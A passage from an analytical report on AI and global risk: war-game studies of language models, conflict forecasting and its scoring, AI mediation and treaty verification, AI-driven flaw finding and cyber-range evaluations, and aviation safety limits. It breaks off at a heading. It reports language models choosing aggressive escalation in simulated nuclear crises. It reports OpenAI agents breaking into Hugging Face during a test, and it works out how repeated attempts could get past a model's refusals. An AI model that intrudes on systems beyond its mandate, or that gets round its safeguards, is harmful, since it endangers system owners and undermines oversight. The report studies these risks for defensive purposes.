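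These results are enough to reject the idea that current models are cautious by default when nuclear weapons are involved, but they do not show how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models were playing to win territory, nobody could die, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might never come again. The tournament had only 21 games across seven scenarios, so the percentages could easily be different in another one. No human leaders played, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but also highly sensitive to how the scenario was described.

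The test also leaves out Petrov's task. How ruthlessly a model plays a president may not show how well it can spot reflected sunlight. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a test published in 2026, adds situations involving arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but these are also questions of policy. Anyone who wants to use AI for early warning would need to test it on sensor data that includes false alarms its developers had not seen.

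### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France stated that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States, but the statement is one sentence from a summit and provides no means of checking whether either side complies. Russia has joined neither statement.

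At the United Nations, 165 countries voted in November 2024 for a resolution on military AI in general, and two voted against (Garcia). A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed in late 2025 despite opposition from the United States and Russia. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. The US vote is compatible with its promise of human control, since a government can accept that principle and still object to other countries shaping the rules for its arsenal.

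The nuclear powers would give up little by keeping these promises, because few leaders want to hand the final decision to a machine. But the Lima statement covers only that decision. By its standard, a president is in control even with eight minutes to decide and a screen showing that software has already combined the sensor data and rated an attack 97% certain. The officials who nearly sent a boarding party onto the Chinese ship were also in control by that standard.

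Petrov, who judged the 1983 alarm to be false, was much earlier in the chain than the leaders who would decide on a launch. The 2022 wording comes closer to protecting his role because it includes the actions that inform a decision. To put this into practice, governments could require that someone who understands the sensors sees their original readings before a warning reaches the leadership, and can report a false alarm without fear of punishment. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook.

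## Forecasting wars and analysing crises

Early-warning satellites give leaders minutes to respond to an attack that may already have begun. A forecast that a war is becoming more likely could give them months, long enough for diplomacy. Two kinds of AI produce such forecasts. Narrow models estimate how many people will die in armed conflicts over the coming months, while language models can estimate the probability of almost any precisely described event.

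### From reported deaths to a monthly forecast

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes conflict forecasts for each of the next 36 months. VIEWS uses a database of reported deaths in armed conflict, each with a date and a place. It adds up the deaths per month for every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also for squares about 55 km wide (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*).

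Software turns these totals into features, such as the number of deaths last month, the time since the last fighting and the level of nearby violence. It adds facts about politics and terrain, which change more slowly, and one part of the system tracks the topics in news reports, according to ViEWS (2022). Machine-learning models learn from past records which combinations of features tended to precede many deaths, and VIEWS combines their estimates into one forecast.

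Conflict forecasts get most of their predictive power from data on past violence. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), von der Maase argues that a country's economy and government change too slowly to predict short-term swings in fighting. He built a neural network that treats monthly maps of deaths like frames of a film and predicts the next ones. He reports that it outperformed the best existing models, even though it used no other data.

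If past violence predicts so much, simply forecasting the same number of deaths as last month should also do well. In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models were less accurate than this no-change forecast on common measures (Hegre and colleagues).

PRIO then held a second contest, in which 13 teams gave probabilities for different death tolls. The organisers added a benchmark called Conflictology, which takes a country's last 12 monthly totals and gives each an equal chance of recurring. If a country had ten months without deaths, one with 30 and one with 80, it gives an 83% chance of no deaths next month and about 8% for each of the other totals. According to PRIO, Conflictology led the country rankings in February 2025, partway through the year of forecasts, and a version that includes neighbouring squares led the grid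 rankings.

More complex models can also predict violence in too many places. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares around the border between Kenya and Somalia. Only seven squares had that many, and a rival model, ShapeFinder, forecast eight such squares. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which gives this example, likens the VIEWS forecast to a blurred copy of the previous year's map. One border region isn't enough to show which model is better, but it illustrates how a forecast can rely on past violence.

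### Wars that have not started

For a country at peace, the twelve monthly death counts that Conflictology draws on are all zero, so it gives no chance of a new war. It could still lead the rankings because outbreaks are so rare. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months have no deaths, and an average score over thousands of easily predicted peaceful months and a few long wars is a poor measure of how well a model anticipates new wars. Hegre and colleagues found that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

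Forecasting a single number is part of the problem. If rising tension lifts a country's monthly chance of war from 0.1% to 2%, the most likely death toll is still zero. An average doesn't help much either, since 1.2 expected deaths could mean one or two deaths every month or a 1% chance of 120. A forecast that gives a probability for each death toll would show the twentyfold rise.

A warning that war is 2% likely can be worth acting on, even though no war follows 49 times out of 50. Suppose a team of mediators costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of preventing a war that would do $10 billion of damage. If the risk of war is 2%, the team prevents $20 million of damage on average, four times its cost. If the risk is 0.1%, it prevents only $1 million, less than its cost.

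News reports might give warning of a conflict before anyone has died. One entry in the PRIO contest combined conflict history with 15 topics that software had extracted from more than six million newspaper articles. But newspapers mostly cover national events, so von der Maase doubts that they can pinpoint local violence. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes language models that use a month of news text to predict, up to three months ahead, whether fighting between two particular opponents will escalate or ease. A mediator could use such predictions, though they help less with a war between parties that nobody is watching yet.

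Some companies claim more than this. Clarke's BBC article *When ripples become tidal waves* reports that Rhombus Power, a US defence contractor, says its AI predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The company published no forecast beforehand, so nobody can check the claim. Rhombus also worked on Raven Sentry, a US system that reportedly predicted Taliban attacks with 70% accuracy, about as well as human analysts but much faster. However, Afghanistan was already at war, so the system had many earlier attacks to learn from.

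A war that became a global catastrophe would differ even more from the training data. The VIEWS records begin in 1990 and contain no nuclear war or war between great powers. The eventual size of a war is also very hard to forecast. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) applied a statistical model to three civil wars under way in 2008 and to hypothetical ones in four large countries, including China and the United States. The forecasts of the final death tolls covered very wide ranges.

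AI may be more useful once a crisis has begun. Anna Knack of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, concluded that prediction technology was generally not yet mature. She considered its most promising uses to be tracking signs of rising risk and working out what could happen immediately after a shock. The New Lines Institute, an American think tank, has used AI to simulate a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and trace its effects on energy, farming and computer chips. In the institute's exercises, AI players were more cautious than human ones, unlike the language models that behaved aggressively in simulated nuclear crises.

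### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model can work on questions that no database covers. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It retrieves recent documents and discards any that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model compares their reasoning and produces the final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

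Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast by software from another company, FutureSearch, on whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the software had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Its explanation was that several things all had to happen, including the development and widespread use of vaccines against more than 200 viruses. Three independent conditions, each with a 40% chance of being met, would give a similar combined probability of about 6%.

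Combining forecasts removes some of the random error. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors of individual forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts cuts the variance by 40%, and no number of forecasts can cut it by more than half. Models from different companies should share fewer errors than repeated runs of the same model, which is a good reason to mix them.

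AI forecasting systems can do a great deal of research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's software interpreted Amharic-language election results from Ethiopia for one forecasting question. It also lists weaknesses, such as overconfidence, mistakes with probability and trouble opening some websites.

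### AI against expert forecasters

Developers can test a system on questions about past events by giving it only information from before each event. But the answer may leak through the search results or the model's training, and *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests. Questions about future events provide better evidence. In four quarterly contests on such questions from mid-2024 to mid-2025, professional forecasters beat a team of bots each time, and the gap did not narrow.

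In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that on its benchmark, ForecastBench, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. One study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

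On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

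The contest rewarded forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favours software that can update its forecasts at any hour. Updating at any hour is useful in a crisis, but it is not the same as better judgement. The questions covered only about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

The claim about ForecastBench is also disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

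Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems lean on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any ForecastBench entrant reliably beat those prices. After correcting for the number of entrants, it found that none did, including the superforecasters. The market comparison therefore can't show that either the AI systems or the superforecasters added much information beyond the market price. For an unexpected war, there may be no market for AI systems to copy.

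Still, AI has become a strong and cheap forecaster of short-term events that people write about. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars (Hindustan Times). At that price, a foreign ministry could afford forecasts on hundreds of possible flashpoints every day.

### Why a good score says little about catastrophes

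The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench now converts this to a scale on which constant 50% guesses earn 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The conversion doesn't change the rankings.

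Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980100 | 0.000100 | 0.009900 |
| 0.1% | 0.998001 | 0.000001 | 0.009981 |

The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.000081, while the difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0018 from question to question, some 22 times as much. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0018 ÷ √n, so it takes about 2,000 questions for the advantage to equal two standard errors. Even then, a test would have only about an even chance of measuring an advantage that large. With just 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better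 score.

Another common measure, the logarithmic score, penalises the 0.1% forecast more heavily when the event happens, but telling it apart from a 1% forecast would still take about 1,100 questions. At one question a year about nuclear war, that is more than a thousand years. Asking about many countries at once helps less than it seems to, because one crisis can decide many of the answers. The difference between the forecasts matters because, for a war that would kill 10 million people, a 1% chance means 100,000 expected deaths and a 0.1% chance means 10,000.

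In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions answered by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. Thirty-eight questions are far too few to show whose estimates of the rare catastrophes were right. Forecasters can build a track record on more common events that often precede wars, such as border clashes, but this helps only if skill at forecasting clashes carries over to forecasting wars.

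### Building the protective tools first

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up the development of AI tools that could help people survive dangerous technologies. Their examples include forecasting systems, automated negotiators and tools for checking that countries keep to treaties.

Their argument depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose AI will enable a new kind of attack in 20 months and a defence against it in 22. Bringing the defence forward by just three months would reverse the order. They suggest collecting specialised training data, building the software around the models, persuading companies to reserve computing power and preparing institutions to use the results. One group can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require wide agreement. They therefore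 want about 30% of people who work on existential risk to focus on such tools now.

Forecasting partly tests whether valuable tools need an extra push beyond what markets provide. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that markets will eventually supply such tools, and forecasting tools arrived within 18 months of their essay, largely because people could make money from them. A co-founder of Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Public money would probably do more good where hedge funds have little reason to pay, such as warnings of new wars in poor countries or tools for verifying treaties.

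### Mediation and verification

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on divisive political questions. One language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Across more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

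The human mediators were other participants, not trained diplomats, and nobody in the groups commanded an army or had to win support at home for a compromise. Participants also had little reason to lie, whereas governments at war do, because a side that admits it would accept less will probably get less. A trusted AI could in theory receive both sides' secret minimum terms and reveal only whether a deal was possible, but each side could still exaggerate its minimum. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every deal that would benefit both sides when each has private information. This limit also applies to AI mediators, although they can save time and suggest compromises nobody had considered.

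Verification could let governments accept some agreements they now reject because they expect the other side to cheat. If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of detecting a secret weapons programme, the programme has a 34% chance of going undetected for three years. If AI analysis of satellite images doubled the annual chance of detection to 60%, the chance of going undetected for three years would fall to about 6%. But monitoring 1,000 sites every month with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 12 false accusations a year, and a few of those could wreck a treaty.

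Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also imagine AI inspectors that could examine secret sites without leaking what they found. This is attractive because governments often refuse inspections to protect legitimate secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspector's software and hardware, since a hidden flaw could let one side spy or cheat. The two countries could start with a narrow model that answers one question about one type of site, because experts from both could test it far more thoroughly than a general-purpose system.

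### Small groups and early promises

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves worry that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Monitoring that finds secret weapons could also find dissidents, and a system that helps allies agree could help conspirators do the same. A forecaster good enough to warn a country of an invasion could also tell the invader whether other countries were likely to respond and when the risk was lowest. Publishing forecasts, as VIEWS does, at least gives the victim the same information.

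Another worry is that countries could use AI to make their threats binding. A country might commit itself to punishing anyone who refuses its demands, and its rivals might hurry to commit themselves first. If two of them made incompatible threats, neither could back down. Binding commitments are not always harmful. Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet launch system, may have given leaders a reason to wait before launching. But Perimeter was meant for retaliation after an attack, while a threat meant to extract concessions gives rivals a reason to test it.

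Even a well-meant agreement could lock in a mistake. If governments had fixed the rules for AI in 2023 and given software the power to enforce them, those rules would be based on systems that are now long out of date. Expiry dates and human approval for enforcement would reduce this danger, but would also make the promises less credible. For now, it is safer to start with tools that inform people or suggest terms than with tools that enforce agreements.

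### Would leaders use the forecasts?

A warning may also fail because leaders ignore it. In early 2022 the United States publicly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but several European governments did not believe it. Better forecasts might not have changed their minds.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND offer a partial explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help leaders judge whether a particular action would change it. They need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of war if they send peacekeepers and the chance if they don't. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

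Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Governments tend to send peacekeepers to the most dangerous places, so war may be more likely where peacekeepers are present even if they reduce the risk. Researchers can't rerun history to measure the real effect, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. Success there would be encouraging, although diplomacy allows many more possible actions than Freeciv.

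It is hard to tell how much governments already rely on forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, lists the British, German and Canadian governments as users of VIEWS, but adds that PRIO usually can't learn how they use it because of political sensitivity. If a government prevents a war after a warning, the forecast will look like a false alarm, which makes the benefit of forecasting even harder to prove.

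As with asteroids, governments could agree on the response before a warning comes. PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a scheme that would use conflict forecasts to help trigger funding to prevent food crises. The work is unfinished, and an automatic payment would be a poor substitute for diplomacy. But a foreign ministry could adopt a modest version. Whenever the forecast risk for a country passed an agreed level, a senior official would have to meet the ministry's analysts for that country within a week and record a decision.

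## Finding software flaws before attackers do

People who find a software flaw can often fix it themselves, whereas a war forecast is useful only if officials act on it. The flaw is gone once someone has rewritten the faulty code and users have installed the new version. Frontier AI has become very good at finding such flaws, but attackers can use the same skill to break in.

### One flaw in many places

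A hospital, a water company and a bank may all run the same operating system. Their programs also share many open-source components, whose code anyone can read and reuse. A flaw in one of these components can therefore cause failures across otherwise unrelated organisations.

In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan tried to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small tool in several versions of Linux, as Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) recounts. An engineer caught it because his logins had become half a second slower. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide.

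People disagree about whether such an event could become a global catastrophe. One reason it might is that other essential services depend on electricity. Without power, water pumps and card payments stop, and hospital generators run out of fuel within days. An attacker who damaged large transformers could leave a region waiting months for replacements. The AI company Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the organisations it works with could affect more than 100 million people, though "affect" can mean anything from losing access to a website to losing power.

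Past cyberattacks fell far short of a global catastrophe. The costliest, the NotPetya malware of 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, a thousandth of Cernev's $10 trillion threshold. When hackers cut power to some 230,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Utilities also use different equipment, so one flaw rarely gives attackers access to all of them. The world economy produces roughly $110 trillion a year, so an attack would have to stop half of it for about two months to reach the threshold. An attack probably couldn't do that through a software flaw alone, but it might if it destroyed equipment or came during a war or pandemic.

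### From suspicion to repair

A language model looks for flaws by reading a program's code and identifying places where the program might mishandle unexpected data. The system then tests each suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the program. If the copy crashes or leaks protected data, the flaw is real. The model rewrites the faulty lines, and the system checks that the same test no longer causes a crash or leak and that the program still works normally.

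Older tools mostly feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for a crash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that such tools ran one faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, five million times without detecting the flaw, which was 16 years old when an AI model found it. Michael Brown of the security company Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that AI is especially useful for finding errors of logic, which older tools would not flag. These errors are also harder to confirm, since they may not cause a crash. A repair that passes every test can still break something the tests don't cover, which is a serious worry for a power station.

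### DARPA's contest

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a two-year contest for systems that do all of this without human help. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results.

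| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 |

DARPA knew how many flaws it had planted, so it could calculate that the systems found 86% of them. Nobody can calculate this rate for real software, because the total number of flaws is unknown. The rate may be different for real flaws, which can be subtler than planted ones. The systems repaired 11 real flaws, all in programs written in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They repaired none of the six real flaws they found in C, the language of much of the world's operating-system code.

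DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but completing a task could mean only proving that a flaw existed. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs. One system working alone would probably cost less per repair, since the seven systems often duplicated each other's work.

By March 2026 the teams had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Infrastructure operators showed less interest. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. In an interview with Cybersecurity Dive, one of its researchers blamed red tape and slow-moving industries.

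### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave defenders early access through a programme named Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers.

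The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partner figures came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 fixes, equal to about 7% of the number of flaws. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the partners keep their findings private.

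The open-source work is easier to follow. The table combines the May figures from Anthropic and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with the November figures from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
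| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. Between the two dates they repaired about three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. At that rate of repair, the 4,458 flaws still unrepaired in November would take almost four years to clear, though some are minor and some may not be real. Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, because outside security firms have to reproduce and assess them first and had reviewed only 6,376. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

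Companies that repair their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and customers of Claude Security, a product based on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 in three weeks. So the delay in open-source software is due more to a shortage of people than to the difficulty of the repairs.

Patrick Garrity is much less impressed in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger and calls the result "a staggering failure". It is unclear why the ledger and the dashboard differ. He also questions Anthropic's claim that 94% of the reviewed findings were real. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received 34 unreviewed findings from a free Anthropic scanner and decided that 19 were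 not vulnerabilities. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no danger in it, but curl's figure matters more to a maintainer with little time.

Garrity also argues that the flaws can't have been very dangerous, because attackers have used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This argument is weaker, because attackers should never get to use a flaw that defenders repair in time. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral.

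### What the same skill does for an attacker

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, as AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and it finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

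Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate on the first range doubled, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests an improvement. In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can double the success rate. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

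The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. A large bank has staff watching for intruders at night, while a small water company may have none, so the results probably apply better to the water company. AISI is building harder simulated networks with active defences.

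OpenAI's rules include capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards. The highest threshold for computer security is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A model also reaches it if it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a general instruction, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level.

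OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one prohibited request through, so OpenAI also has to notice repeated attempts and close the account. Refusals also don't prevent every danger. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face with no malicious user involved.

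### Who gains?

Defenders have two advantages. They can search their code before releasing it, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. But an attacker needs only one system without the fix. If 100,000 organisations use a program and 99% of them install the fix in time, 1,000 are still exposed.

Fixing even some software flaws makes a global catastrophe less likely, because an attacker who wants to cut off power across several continents needs a great many exposed systems at once, while a criminal who wants a ransom needs only one exposed hospital. But the organisations that are slowest to fix flaws tend to be the ones people depend on most. Health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

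How long a system is exposed depends on the defenders' head start:

days exposed = days to write the repair + days to install it − head start

Maintainers take about two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If defenders can use such a model six months before attackers can, an organisation that installs repairs within 90 days will be protected well before attackers get the model. A hospital that takes 491 days to install them would be exposed for almost 11 months. With a year's head start, it would still be exposed for more than four months.

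Restricting access is meant to provide this head start, which may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts by May, matching Mythos Preview's April result. A company can monitor its users and refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can avoid those controls once an equally capable open-weight model is available, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. For attackers without a skilled team of their own, the head start therefore lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up.

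Restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a vital component may find it harder to prove who they are than a bank does. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access, with stricter checks for riskier work. The US government helps vet applicants who want to test systems such as power grids and flight control.

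Whether defenders win in the long run depends partly on whether software runs out of flaws that AI can find. The overlap between two independent searches helps estimate how many flaws a program contains. If each search finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably contains about 200 (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only five are the same, it probably contains about 2,000. The estimate is usually too low because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws. A stronger model may also find kinds of flaw that neither search could.

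Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same flaws. This is encouraging in the long run but dangerous in the meantime, because an attacker's model may find a flaw before its maintainer fixes it. From January 2027, the company will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

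A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but it can't make a hospital replace the software in an old scanner. In a joint report described by CyberScoop, three security organisations expect many organisations to be overwhelmed in the near term because attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits to help open-source projects with repairs, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, but the credits cover computing, not maintainers' time. Hospitals and utilities that can't patch quickly can still disconnect old machines from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and practise working by hand. These measures also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

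## How airliners became safe

Aircraft makers can't release a product first and repair its flaws later, as software companies often do, because a serious flaw may become apparent only when it kills everyone on board. Governments therefore have to approve an airliner's design before airlines may carry passengers in it. Early jets still crashed often, and making flying as safe as it is now took decades of engineering, rules and accident investigations.

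### The accident record

In 2025 airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association. Eight of the accidents were fatal, but most hurt nobody. In a typical accident, a plane scraped its tail on the runway or was damaged on the ground.

| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Over 35 |
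| 1969 | Under 5 |
| 2012–2016 | 0.29 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.18 |

The first two figures come from Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* and cover only jets. The last two come from IATA and include propeller aircraft with turbine engines. This difference in coverage is small compared with the roughly 200-fold fall. MIT News reports that a passenger's risk has also fallen, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

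Figures for a single year depend heavily on definitions. The United Nations' aviation agency counted four fatal accidents in 2025, half as many as IATA, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. IATA counted 394 deaths on board, while Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 67. Boeing leaves out propeller aircraft, and it also excluded the Air India crash that killed 241 people on board because the experts who classify accidents had not yet categorized it. The sources agree much more closely over longer periods. In Boeing's data, the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before.

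### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known risk threshold concerns failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. In the United States, each such failure may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a 1988 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for this limit.

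Engineers derived this number from the accident record of the time. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems, such as the controls or the electrics, caused about a tenth of them. New designs were supposed to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause one accident per 10 million hours. The engineers then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a crash, and gave each an equal share:

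1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The International Federation of Airworthiness still explains the limit with the same 100 conditions, but that number was assumed for convenience, not counted. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause an accident every million hours.

Fatal accidents from all causes are now rarer than the limit allows for system failures alone. Jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so if each only just met the limit, system failures would cause about eight crashes a year. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025. IATA's figure of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is roughly one per 13 million hours, since an average jet flight lasts about 2.4 hours.

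### Why test flights cannot prove it

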